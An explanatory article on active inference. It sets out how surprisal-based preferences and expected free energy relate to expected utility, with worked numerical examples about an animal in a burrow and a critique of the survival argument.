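# Surprisal as a measure of goals: instrumental value in active inference and its relation to expected utility

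## Background: surprisal, models of the world and expected utility

Active inference is a mathematical theory of perception and action. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues at University College London developed it as an account of the brain, and researchers in psychiatry, robotics and machine learning have since adopted it. In most decision theories, each outcome has a number, called its utility or reward, and the agent maximises the average. An active inference agent instead has a probability distribution over observations, with higher probability on those it prefers. It rates a course of action partly by the surprisal of the resulting observations, which measures how improbable they are under that distribution.

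Researchers disagree about how using surprisal to measure goals relates to maximising expected utility. Some regard the approach as a more general theory that contains utility maximisation as a special case, and some as ordinary utility theory in new notation. Others think it is a different objective, or that it confuses what an agent expects with what it wants. Judging between these views requires a little information theory and decision theory.

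### Surprisal and its averages

The surprisal of an outcome is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, −ln p(o). An outcome that is certain has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisals of independent outcomes add. The unit is the nat, from the "natural units" in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Logarithms to base 2 would give bits.

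Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that surprisal only measures how unusual an observation is under some distribution. Despite the name, it is not a feeling. The choice of distribution matters because the same observation can have low surprisal under what an agent predicts and high surprisal under what it prefers.

An animal in a burrow may be warm or cold on a given evening. If p assigns a probability of 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold, being warm has a surprisal of 0.105 nats and being cold has a surprisal of 2.303 nats.

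Entropy is the average surprisal of outcomes that come from the same distribution that scores them:

H(p) = −Σ p(o) ln p(o)

For the burrow this is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. With two outcomes, entropy is zero when one of them is certain and highest, at ln 2 or 0.693 nats, when they are equally likely. Shannon proved that only this formula, up to a choice of unit, meets three requirements. The measure must vary continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and, when a choice is split into two successive choices, equal the weighted sum of their separate values. He thought, however, that the real justification for the definition would lie in its implications rather than in this proof.

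Now let the outcomes come from one distribution, q, while another, p, supplies the surprisals. The average is the cross-entropy:

H(q, p) = −Σ q(o) ln p(o)

Suppose the burrow becomes draughty and the animal is now warm only half the time. Its average surprisal under the old distribution p is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.204 nats. This average is a cross-entropy, and so is the expected surprisal in active inference, where q is the distribution of predicted observations and p is the distribution of preferred ones.

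Part of that 1.204 comes from the evenness of q itself, which has an entropy of 0.693. The remainder is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from p:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(o) ln [q(o) / p(o)] = H(q, p) − H(q)

The divergence here is 0.511 nats. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping q and p changes the value (to 0.368 nats in this example), so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

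When an agent can choose q, the choice that minimises cross-entropy can differ from the one that minimises divergence, and much of the dispute over active inference depends on this small difference. If p is still 90 per cent warm, an animal that made itself warm every evening would have a cross-entropy of 0.105, the lowest possible. Its divergence from p would also be 0.105, whereas an animal that was cold one evening in ten would have a divergence of zero.

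### Models with hidden states

An agent rarely observes what it needs to know. For example, an animal feels warm or cold but does not see whether its burrow is sealed or draughty. A generative model relates hidden states, such as the condition of the burrow, to observations, such as warmth. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) describes such a model as a "recipe" for producing observations from hidden states. The model has a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and a likelihood, p(o|s), which gives the probability of each observation in each state.

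Let the prior probability of a sealed burrow be 0.8 and of a draughty one 0.2. Let the animal be warm with probability 0.95 in a sealed burrow and 0.7 in a draughty one. The overall probability of warmth is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9, as before. If the animal feels cold, Bayes' rule runs the recipe backwards:

p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o)

The probability of a draught rises from 0.2 to 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6. This revised distribution over hidden states is the posterior.

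Adding actions and time gives a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard formal setting for decisions under uncertainty. As Da Costa and colleagues define it, a POMDP consists of

- finite sets of states, actions and observations, and a finite number of time steps;
- a probability for each starting state;
- a probability for each next state, given the current state and the action;
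- a probability for each observation, given the state;
- a reward for each state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the agent can observe the state directly, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. An active inference agent uses the probabilities of a POMDP as its generative model. It can use them to work out how probable each future observation is under any course of action.

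### Free energy and the principle named after it

To find the surprisal of an observation under its model, an agent needs p(o), and p(o) is a sum over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. The burrow has two. A realistic model has far too many to add up. Variational free energy is a way round this. Write q(s) for the agent's current belief about the hidden state, whatever it happens to be. Then, using p(o, s) = p(s|o) p(o),

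F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

F = −ln p(o) + D(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) ≥ −ln p(o)

The inequality holds because a divergence is never negative. So free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, and equals it when the belief is the exact posterior. The agent can compute the top line without knowing p(o), since it contains only the belief and the model's joint probabilities.

If the animal feels cold but still assigns a draught a probability of 0.2, its free energy is 2.637 nats. Changing that probability to 0.6 lowers the free energy to 2.303 nats, which is the surprisal of being cold and the lowest value any belief can give. In larger problems, the agent usually searches only a simple family of beliefs, such as those that treat the hidden variables as independent, so some gap between free energy and surprisal remains. This free energy is different from the one in thermodynamics. Machine learning researchers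 use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound.

According to the free energy principle, anything that persists can be described as minimising the surprisal of its sensory states. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, begin from the biological premise that a living thing must keep to a limited range of states, as a fish must keep to water. On their assumptions, the long-run average of surprisal equals the entropy of the creature's sensory signals, so a creature that keeps its surprisal low also keeps its signals within a narrow range. The creature cannot compute surprisal, but it can compute free energy and lower that instead. In a later version, set out in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) start from physics and ask, "if things exist, what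 must they do?"

The 2022 paper likens the principle to the principle of least action in mechanics, which does not by itself tell anyone how to throw a ball. It holds that the principle, as mathematics, cannot be falsified, but that a specific generative model of a specific creature can be. Gershman finds that the principle has no fixed set of distinctive claims, because its claims change with the assumptions made. For an agent that only observes, and whose beliefs may take any form, it is equivalent to Bayesian inference. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, the mathematician Lancelot Da Costa (2023) recalls that he met the principle as a student and judged it "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. The thesis sets out to supply those foundations.

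Active inference grew out of the free energy principle when its proponents extended it to action. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* traces the perceptual half back to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist who held that perception is a kind of unconscious inference. Free energy depends on both the agent's beliefs and its observations, so the agent can lower it by changing either. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy describes perception as changing the hypothesis to fit the data, and action as changing the data to fit the hypothesis. According to *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, a philosophical critique of Hohwy's reading, only action reduces surprisal itself, while perception tightens the bound that free energy places on it. In the burrow example, the cold animal lowers its free energy from 2.637 nats to 2.303 by revising its beliefs,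 and to 0.105 by plugging the draught and getting warm.

A simulation from the 2009 paper shows an agent acting to fulfil its expectations. Friston and colleagues built an agent whose generative model was a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system whose path loops endlessly around two centres. The agent therefore expected to move in loops, although an object left alone in its surroundings would have come to rest. Because the experimenters gave these expectations very high precision, the agent removed the mismatch by moving rather than by revising them, and it kept to the looping path even when an outside force pushed it. When the experimenters switched action off, the agent only drifted around its resting point.

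That agent reacts to its current sensations. An agent that compares possible futures needs to score observations it has not yet made. Active inference does this with another quantity, expected free energy.

### Expected utility

Decision theory starts from preferences. Its agent ranks lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and under certain conditions one can represent the whole ranking by attaching a number u(o) to each outcome and taking the average:

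E[u] = Σ p(o) u(o)

Suppose warmth has a utility of 1 and cold a utility of 0. A burrow that is warm nine evenings in ten has an expected utility of 0.9, and one that is warm half the time has 0.5. If the animal picks between them by tossing a fair coin, its expected utility is 0.7, halfway between the two. This is what it means for expected utility to be linear in the probabilities. Entropy is not linear. The coin toss yields warmth 70 per cent of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.611 nats, above the halfway point between the two burrows' entropies (0.509).

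The theory goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book on games. In its usual modern form it has four axioms. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences are transitive. They are continuous, so that if L is better than M and M better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. The last axiom, independence, carries the linearity. For any lotteries L, M and N, and any probability α greater than zero,

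L is at least as good as M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N is at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N.

In other words, mixing the same chance of N into both L and M doesn't change the choice between them. The axiom rules out caring about the spread of outcomes for its own sake. Suppose the animal prefers being warm nine evenings in ten to both being always warm and being always cold. No utilities for warm and cold can reproduce that ranking, because a weighted average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one.

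The utilities are not unique. Multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding any constant to them all, leaves every ranking of lotteries unchanged. Utilities of 50 and 10 would represent the animal's preferences as well as 1 and 0. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, and only the relative sizes of the differences matter. Adding a second quantity with a fixed unit, such as information in nats, removes the freedom to rescale, because doubling the utilities then doubles their weight relative to the information.

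### Rewards over time, plans and policies

Many problems call for a series of decisions. The usual objective, in control theory and in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning that trains agents on rewards), is the expected sum of the rewards still to come:

E[R(s₁) + R(s₂) + … + R(s_T)]

Over an unlimited future the sum of rewards may be infinite, so researchers commonly multiply the reward at step t by the t-th power of a discount factor between 0 and 1. With or without discounting, the expected sum is an expected utility, where each outcome is a whole history and its utility is the sum of its rewards. This assumes that the utility of a history is a sum, which does not follow from the four axioms.

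When an agent makes several decisions, it can choose either a plan or a policy. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, while a policy is a rule that picks each action based on what the agent has observed so far. Suppose the draught is equally likely to come from the north hole or the south hole, and the animal has time to sniff once and then plug one hole. The best plan, "sniff, then plug north", keeps it warm half the time, while the policy "sniff, then plug whichever hole leaks" keeps it warm every time. A plan is a policy that ignores observations, so the best policy can never do worse than the best plan. Sniffing earns no reward itself, but a reward maximiser values it because it shows which hole to plug. Gershman notes that in such problems the utility function doesn't need to reward information separately.

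The terms are easy to confuse because active inference papers often use "policy" to mean a fixed sequence of actions. Da Costa and colleagues warn about this and use the term "action sequence" instead.

Expected utility and expected surprisal have the same form. Both multiply the probability of each outcome by a number assigned to that outcome, then add up the results. In *The free-energy principle* (2010), Friston treats value and surprise as complementary aspects of one quantity. *Perceptual awareness and active inference* shows how to convert between them. If a creature acts to maximise some function of its observations, we can treat that function as the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant, and the creature then counts as seeking its most probable observations. Gershman thought this odd at first glance, and asked "why should utility be proportional to probability?" The substitution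 is easy to make formally, but it leaves open whether the improbability of an observation can stand in for its badness.

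## How preferred observations become a score for actions

To rate a plan, an active inference agent needs a generative model, a belief about the present state, and a preference distribution P̃(o). The tilde distinguishes the preferences from P(o), which usually means the probability that the model gives an observation. Many papers write the preferences as P(o) too, and Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, warn against confusing the two. The model's probability changes as the agent learns, while the agent's preferences usually stay fixed. After one cold evening, the animal in the burrow would lower its predicted probability of warmth for the next evening from 0.9 to 0.8, but it would want to be warm as much as before.

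### Predicting observations and averaging their surprisal

The agent begins by predicting what each plan would bring. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, simulated rats choosing between the arms of a maze. Their rat starts from a belief about its present situation, which may be uncertain, and works out which states the plan would probably lead to and which observations those states would probably produce. For each step t of a plan,

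Q(sₜ) = Σ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) Q(sₜ₋₁)

Q(oₜ) = Σ P(oₜ | sₜ) Q(sₜ)

The first sum is over the states at the previous step, and the second is over the states at the current step. Suppose a sealed burrow has a 0.1 chance of developing a draught overnight, and a draught never stops by itself. If the probability of a draught is 0.2 today, tomorrow it will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The predicted probability of warmth tomorrow is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.7 = 0.88.

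These predictions run forward without any new observations. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) calls them "open-loop" because the agent doesn't account for how feeling warm or cold along the way would change its beliefs. For the same reason, as *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) notes, the score applies to plans and not to policies. Agents can partly compensate by rescoring their plans after every observation. The rat in Pezzulo and colleagues' work does this, and can drop a plan halfway through.

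Next, the agent looks up the surprisal of each possible observation under the preference distribution and averages, using the predicted probabilities as weights:

expected surprisal = −Σ Q(o) ln P̃(o)

The plan's instrumental value is the negative of this quantity. Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019) explain in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* that undesired outcomes count as unexpected from the start, so an agent that avoids surprising outcomes will find plans that lead to the outcomes it prefers.

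If the animal's preference distribution gives warmth a probability of 0.95 and cold 0.05, their surprisals are 0.051 and 2.996 nats. If the animal expects to be warm in its burrow with probability 0.9, the expected surprisal of an evening there is 0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996 = 0.346 nats. For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

The order of the two distributions matters. If the agent instead used its preferences as the weights and its predictions for the surprisals, the score would measure how well its predictions under each plan fit a world in which its preferences were already met. Any plan that ruled out a preferred observation would then have an infinite score, however good its actual results.

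### Subtracting information gain

The second part of the score measures how much the agent expects to learn. For each possible observation, the agent works out what it would then believe about the hidden state and how far this belief would be from its present prediction. It averages these divergences over the observations it predicts:

information gain = Σ Q(o) D(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s))

Feeling warm would lower the animal's probability of a draught from 0.2 to 0.156, a divergence of 0.0066 nats. Feeling cold would raise it to 0.6, a divergence of 0.382 nats. Warmth is nine times as likely as cold, so the animal will usually learn little about draughts from an evening in the burrow. The information gain is 0.9 × 0.0066 + 0.1 × 0.382 = 0.044 nats.

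Expected free energy, usually written G, is the difference between the two parts:

G = −Σ Q(o) ln P̃(o) − Σ Q(o) D(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s))

For the burrow, G is 0.346 − 0.044 = 0.302 nats. The agent prefers plans with low G, so it will accept a plan with a worse expected observation if it expects to learn enough from the plan. Both parts are in nats, and one nat of information offsets exactly one nat of surprisal. Wei reports that many researchers find this shared unit one of the formula's main attractions.

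The agent may be unsure of the probabilities in its own model as well as of hidden states, and it can gain information about both. In an example from Schwartenbeck and colleagues, someone who wonders whether there is milk in their tea is uncertain about a state, while someone who wonders what milky tea tastes like is uncertain about the model. *Planning and navigation as active inference* has a separate term for each kind of information, calling information about states "salience" and information about the model's parameters "novelty". The agent in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, a technical note by Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), also seeks information about which of several models is correct. In each case the agent subtracts the expected information gain from the same total, and the instrumental term does not change.

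### The 2015 paper and the two forms of the score

The split into instrumental value and information gain comes from Friston, Rigoli and colleagues (2015), in *Active inference and epistemic value*. They called the two parts extrinsic and epistemic value, and identified the first with expected utility, defined by the agent's prior preferences. Their derivation, which Pezzulo and colleagues repeat, begins with the formula for variational free energy. Because the future observations are still unknown, it averages over them as well as over the states:

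G = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

The joint probability P(o, s) equals P(s|o) P(o). The derivation replaces P(s|o) with Q(s|o), the belief the agent expects to hold after the observation, and uses P(o) as the preference distribution. The terms can then be regrouped as expected surprisal minus information gain. Treating P(o) as a preference is a choice, and researchers dispute whether the free energy principle requires the resulting formula.

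The formula adds instrumental value and expected information gain at every step, so a large enough difference in instrumental value will outweigh the available information from the beginning. According to Friston and colleagues, an agent using this formula seeks information until there is none left to gain, after which instrumental value alone guides it. That describes many of the simulations well, although the formula doesn't require that order.

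The same score has a second standard form. Bayes' rule gives

Q(s|o) / Q(s) = P(o|s) / Q(o)

Information gain is the average logarithm of the left-hand side, so it is also the average logarithm of the right-hand side. That average is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the state:

information gain = H[Q(o)] − Σ Q(s) H[P(o|s)]

Now substitute this into G. The expected surprisal minus H[Q(o)] is a cross-entropy minus an entropy, which is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. So

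G = D(Q(o) ‖ P̃(o)) + Σ Q(s) H[P(o|s)]

The first term is the risk, which measures how far the predicted observations differ from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity, the average uncertainty about observations that remains when the hidden state is known. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives switching on a light in a dark room as an example of reducing ambiguity. In economics, risk instead means uncertainty with known probabilities, and ambiguity means that the probabilities are unknown.

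We can see how the terms combine by comparing three burrows: the animal's old burrow, one it knows is sealed, and one it knows is warm every evening. All figures except the probabilities are in nats.

| | Old burrow | Sealed burrow | Always-warm burrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of warmth | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Expected surprisal | 0.346 | 0.199 | 0.051 |
| Information gain | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |
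| Risk | 0.021 | 0 | 0.051 |
| Ambiguity | 0.281 | 0.199 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.302 | 0.199 | 0.051 |

Subtracting the third row from the second gives the same total as adding the fourth and fifth. The always-warm burrow has no ambiguity and the lowest total. An agent that considered only risk would instead choose the sealed burrow, which has no risk because it is warm exactly as often as the preference distribution specifies.

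The two forms are equal only if the agent's future beliefs obey Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent computes the information gain with an approximate posterior r(s|o) inside the logarithm, but still averages over its predicted states and observations. The first form then exceeds the second by the average of D(Q(s|o) ‖ r(s|o)), the divergence of the exact posterior from the approximate one. The agent undervalues informative plans because it expects to make poor use of the information.

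Real applications often involve several kinds of observation. In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference (BTAI3MF)*, Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2022) divide the observations into groups, give each group its own preference distribution, and add up the risks. The grouping affects which goals the agent can have. In their test task, the agent must move an object to a place that depends on its shape, so shape and position have to be in the same group. With separate distributions, the agent could prefer a shape and a position, but not a position that depends on the shape.

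### From scores to choices

An active inference agent treats its own future actions as something to infer. It therefore turns the scores into probabilities, using the softmax function:

Q(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′))

Here π is a plan, and the sum runs over all the plans the agent considers. The number γ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best plan. With γ at 1, the animal would choose the old, sealed and always-warm burrows with probabilities of 0.29, 0.33 and 0.38. With γ at 10, the probability of the always-warm burrow rises to 0.76, and as γ grows further, the animal comes closer to always choosing the plan with the lowest score. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* links γ to the agent's confidence in its plans, and suggests that the firing of dopamine neurons may encode this confidence.

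Some versions add terms inside the exponential. In *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, a computational account of insight, the probability of a plan depends on −G before the agent considers its perceptual evidence and on −G − F afterwards, where F is the variational free energy. A plan that fits badly with what the agent has already observed becomes less probable, whatever its value of G. An agent may also have a prior over plans that represents its habits.

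One method for choosing an action is to pick a plan at random according to these probabilities and carry out its next action, as the simulated rat does. Another is to add up the probabilities of all the plans that share the same next action, and take the action with the highest total. If "rest" begins one plan with a probability of 0.4, and "plug the draught" begins two plans with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, an agent using the first method rests with a probability of 0.4. An agent using the second always plugs the draught, even though the most probable plan begins with rest.

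Scoring every plan becomes impractical as plans get longer. With four actions and ten steps there are 4¹⁰ plans, or just over a million, and each further step multiplies the number by four. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* suggests that an agent could stop evaluating a plan once its score is much worse than the best so far. It cites evidence that people do something similar when planning in their heads, giving up on a sequence of actions as soon as they meet a large loss. An agent that uses this method will miss any plan with a bad start and a very good finish.

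### Preferences about states

Some active inference agents have preferences about hidden states instead of observations. The animal might prefer a sealed burrow, say, instead of a feeling of warmth. The score then becomes

G = D(Q(s) ‖ P̃(s)) + Σ Q(s) H[P(o|s)]

Ambiguity is the same as before, but risk now compares predicted states with preferred states. If the agent can observe the state directly, there is no ambiguity and the two kinds of risk are equal. In that setting, Da Costa and colleagues define expected free energy as risk alone.

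When the state is hidden, the two scores generally differ. Preferences over states imply preferences over observations, because the likelihood determines how often each observation would occur if the states followed their preferred distribution:

P̃(o) = Σ P(o|s) P̃(s)

Champion and colleagues show that if the agent derives its observation preferences in this way, the risk over states is never smaller than the risk over observations. The gap is the average divergence between the agent's belief about the state after each observation and the belief it would hold after the same observation if the states had followed the preferred distribution.

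Suppose the animal prefers a sealed burrow with probability 0.9 and a draughty one with probability 0.1. Sealed burrows are warm with probability 0.95 and draughty ones with probability 0.7, so the implied preference for warmth is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.925. The animal's old burrow, which is sealed with probability 0.8 and warm with probability 0.9, has a risk of 0.044 nats over states but only 0.004 nats over observations. Because draughty burrows are also warm most of the time, a fairly large departure from the preferred states has little effect on what the animal feels.

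*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* moves from one kind of risk to the other by assuming that the gap between them is close to zero. This assumption is reasonable when observations reveal the state, and less so when they don't. Champion and colleagues leave open whether agents that use the two scores would behave differently, but they would in at least one simple case. If sealed and draughty burrows felt equally warm, an agent with preferences over observations would score them the same, while an agent with preferences over states would still choose the sealed one.

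The conversion also fails in the other direction, because some preferences over observations do not correspond to any preferences over states. The animal is warm 95 per cent of the time in a sealed burrow and 70 per cent of the time in a draughty one, so no mixture of the two can make it warm 99 per cent of the time. Solving for the mixture anyway gives the sealed burrow a probability of 1.16 and the draughty one −0.16. Champion and colleagues give a similar example with two states and two observations, in which each state produces its own typical observation with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. A preference of 0.8 for one observation and 0.2 for the other would require state probabilities of 2 and −1.

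Even when a preference over observations has a counterpart over states, the two can score actions differently. The only state distribution that makes the animal warm exactly 95 per cent of the time puts all its probability on a sealed burrow. A draughty burrow then has zero probability, so its surprisal is infinite. The old burrow has a 0.2 chance of a draught, so although its expected free energy was 0.302 nats in terms of warmth, its score in terms of states would be infinite.

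An agent can still use either score by itself, and researchers use both. Friston and colleagues put preferences on observations in their 2025 note, while *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* presents the version with states as the standard one. The choice is often practical. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* explains that a designer can specify preferred observations with snapshots of the environment in the desired condition, but that an agent may struggle to match them when each observation is a whole image. Preferred states avoid that problem, but the designer needs to know what the states are. Champion and colleagues point out that if an artificial neural network has learned its own internal states, they may be too tangled for anyone to say which ones the agent should prefer.

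### From utilities to preferences

Often the designer begins with utilities or rewards, and has to turn them into a preference distribution. The usual method is to make the preferred probability of each observation proportional to the exponential of its utility:

P̃(o) = exp(λu(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λu(o′))

The sum Z runs over all possible observations and makes the probabilities add up to one. The positive number λ is the preference precision. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

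−ln P̃(o) = ln Z − λu(o)

So surprisal is a constant minus λ times utility. Averaging over the observations that a plan is likely to bring gives

−E[ln P̃(o)] = ln Z − λE[u(o)]

Since ln Z does not depend on the plan, the plan with the lowest expected surprisal is the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a laboratory animal can receive food, nothing or a shock, with utilities of 2, 0 and −2. If λ = 1, then Z = e² + 1 + e⁻² ≈ 8.524 and ln Z ≈ 2.143.

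| Observation | Utility | Preferred probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 2 | 0.867 | 0.143 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.117 | 2.143 |
| Shock | −2 | 0.016 | 4.143 |

The animal can press one of two levers. The first never does anything, so its expected surprisal is 2.143 nats. The second gives food with a probability of 0.45 and a shock with a probability of 0.55. Its expected surprisal is 0.45 × 0.143 + 0.55 × 4.143 = 2.343 nats. The animal should therefore press the first lever. Expected utility gives the same ranking: 0 for the first lever, and 0.45 × 2 − 0.55 × 2 = −0.2 for the second. The difference in expected surprisal, 0.2 nats, equals the difference in expected utility because λ is 1.

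The construction also works in reverse. If a preference distribution has no zeros, ln P̃(o) can serve as the utility function. An observation with zero probability would have a utility of minus infinity, and the agent would reject any plan with even a one-in-a-billion chance of that observation. Finite utilities never produce a zero, since an exponential is always positive.

The constant ln Z matters when plans differ in length, because it enters the total once for every step. Suppose one plan gives the animal food and ends, while another gives it food followed by a step in which nothing happens. Both have a total utility of 2, but their expected surprisals are 0.143 and 2.286 nats, because the extra step adds 2.143. The plans of Pezzulo and colleagues all have the same length, so the constants cancel. Wei removes the constant by assuming that the rewards are scaled so that Z equals 1. With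 a finite set of observations, no reward can then be greater than zero, because each reward is the logarithm of a probability.

Adding the same amount to every utility leaves the preference distribution unchanged, because it multiplies exp(λu(o)) and Z by the same factor, which cancels. Utilities of 5, 3 and 1 would give the same probabilities as 2, 0 and −2. Multiplying the utilities does change the distribution. Doubling them has the same effect as doubling λ, which raises the preferred probability of food from 0.867 to 0.982 and lowers that of a shock from 0.016 to 0.0003. The expected surprisals of the two levers then differ by 0.4 nats instead of 0.2, but their order is the same.

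λ is easy to confuse with γ, the number in the softmax, especially because the symbols vary between papers. Da Costa and colleagues write the preference precision λ as β, while Schwartenbeck and colleagues use β for a parameter that controls γ. Changing γ multiplies every plan's whole score, so it makes choices more or less random without changing which plan is best. Changing λ affects only the expected surprisal, so it can change which plan is best when the plans also differ in information gain. λ is the number of nats of information that the agent would give up for one unit of utility. With λ at 1, the second lever would become the better choice if pressing it brought more than 0.2 nats of additional information, and with λ at 2 it would need more than 0.4.

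## The view that goals are expectations and expected utility a special case

A designer who turns utilities into a preference distribution takes the utilities as given. The founders of active inference instead hold that an animal starts with expectations about the kind of life it leads, and that having goals amounts to acting on those expectations. On this view, expected utility is a special case that results from leaving out part of the account.

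### The argument from survival

The case for starting with expectations comes from what it takes to stay alive. Friston and colleagues made it in 2009, and it has four steps:

1. An organism that persists occupies only a few of the states it could occupy.
2. Given the kind of organism it is, those states are probable, so they have low surprisal.
3. The organism has a generative model under which the same states are probable. In other words, it expects them.
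4. By acting to fulfil its expectations, the organism stays in those states, and so stays alive.

If this is right, we can explain what an animal pursues without adding rewards. They write that rewards "are just sensory states that are visited frequently".

Living things keep to a narrow range of states, but we can infer little from this about which states they should seek. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads, not where it lies. A body temperature that varies by a degree around 37°C has the same entropy as one that varies in the same way around 20°C. Friston and colleagues say it would be a tautology to call a creature optimal because it persists. Steady sensations also don't guarantee a steady body, since an animal going numb with cold has very steady sensations. Friston and colleagues call low sensory entropy necessary but not sufficient, and assume that natural selection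 has given animals senses that track their condition.

The claim that survivable states are probable requires a probability distribution over states. The 2009 argument uses the share of time that an animal spends in each state. Over an unlimited period, though, an animal is dead almost all of the time. The distribution therefore has to cover only the time when the animal is alive, which makes it favour states compatible with life by definition. It also favours anything else that is typical, so if nearly every animal in a population carries parasites, carrying them has low surprisal.

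The third step moves from a distribution that describes the animal to a model that the animal has. Da Costa argues that if a thing and its surroundings have an attracting stationary state, the thing will look as if it is returning to preferred states after a disturbance. A marble in a bowl does this too, and nobody thinks it has a model of the bowl. Animals do learn models, but a model learned from experience reflects whatever the animal has experienced, so an animal raised in a draughty burrow would learn to expect the cold. Its expectations can keep it warm only if some of them persist despite what it experiences.

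The argument depends mostly on its final step, which goes from how often an animal is in a state to how it chooses. Suppose an animal is well on 90 per cent of days, hungry on 9 per cent and injured on 1 per cent. The surprisals of these outcomes are 0.105, 2.408 and 4.605 nats. If the animal chose so as to minimise expected surprisal, it would accept up to a 51 per cent chance of injury, with a good day otherwise, to avoid a day of certain hunger. If its predators then moved away and injuries fell to one day in a thousand, the surprisal of an injury would rise to 6.908 nats. The animal would become more averse to injuries although they hurt no more than before. Frequencies depend on how dangerous the surroundings are and how well the animal copes, as well as on how much each outcome matters to it.

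Some goals are also rare. An animal may spend one per cent of its time drinking, which gives drinking a surprisal of 4.6 nats. A proponent can reply that drinking is a means to being hydrated, which is a common state. This reply works for needs such as water and warmth, but less well for a Pacific salmon, which spawns once and then dies. A proponent could say that spawning is probable over the whole life of a successful salmon, but then the expectation describes reproduction, which natural selection favours, rather than persistence.

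In practice, proponents don't infer preferences from how often outcomes occur. According to *A formal model of interpersonal inference*, beliefs about outcomes "are not motivationally neutral", because the agent believes that its actions will lead to good outcomes. The paper's model computes those beliefs by applying a softmax function to the returns of each outcome. The survival argument gives a reason to think that evolution has given animals preferences that tend to keep them alive, and one can write such preferences as probabilities. It doesn't show that these probabilities match how often the animal is in each state.

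### The mountain car

The 2009 paper also included a demonstration using the mountain-car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car must park on a hill that its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it first has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Reinforcement learning agents usually learn to do this from rewards.

Friston and colleagues first built an artificial environment in which extra forces, dependent on the car's position and velocity, carried it to the parking place from any starting point. They used a numerical search to find forces that minimised the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the car's long-run distribution and a narrow distribution around the parking place. The agent then spent 16 trials in this environment with its actions switched off, learning how the car travelled as random pushes moved it.

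Next, the researchers removed the extra forces, stopped the learning and let the agent act. The car no longer moved as the agent expected, and the agent acted to cancel the mismatch. The car backed up the far slope, climbed to the parking place and stayed there, even against a simulated wind. When the researchers reduced the precision of the agent's expectations, the car rocked back and forth more than necessary. With still lower precision, it never left the valley. The researchers compared this with the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease, on the hypothesis that dopamine encodes precision.

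The agent received no reward, but its expectations already contained most of what it would otherwise have had to learn from reward. The researchers chose the destination and used a search to find a policy, meaning a rule for which force to apply at each position and velocity. They also gave the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, so it only had to estimate the parameters.

The researchers acknowledged that "it could be said that we have done all the hard work", but replied that the agent itself never has to optimise a policy, because the desired states are in their minds and not in the agent's. They also granted that the controlled environment encodes an implicit cost function. The simulation shows that an agent can carry out a difficult manoeuvre by fulfilling predictions it has learned, but the goal still comes from the designer, as it does in reinforcement learning. In a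 later version, in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the agent receives a cost function directly and finds its goal almost immediately.

### Value as evidence

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, turned the idea into a general thesis. They define the value of an observation as its log probability under the agent's model m:

V(o) = ln P(o | m)

Statisticians call P(o | m) the evidence for the model, because a model gains support when it gave a high probability to what happened. On this definition, value is negative surprisal. An animal that expects to be warm and makes itself warm collects evidence that it is the kind of animal its model describes.

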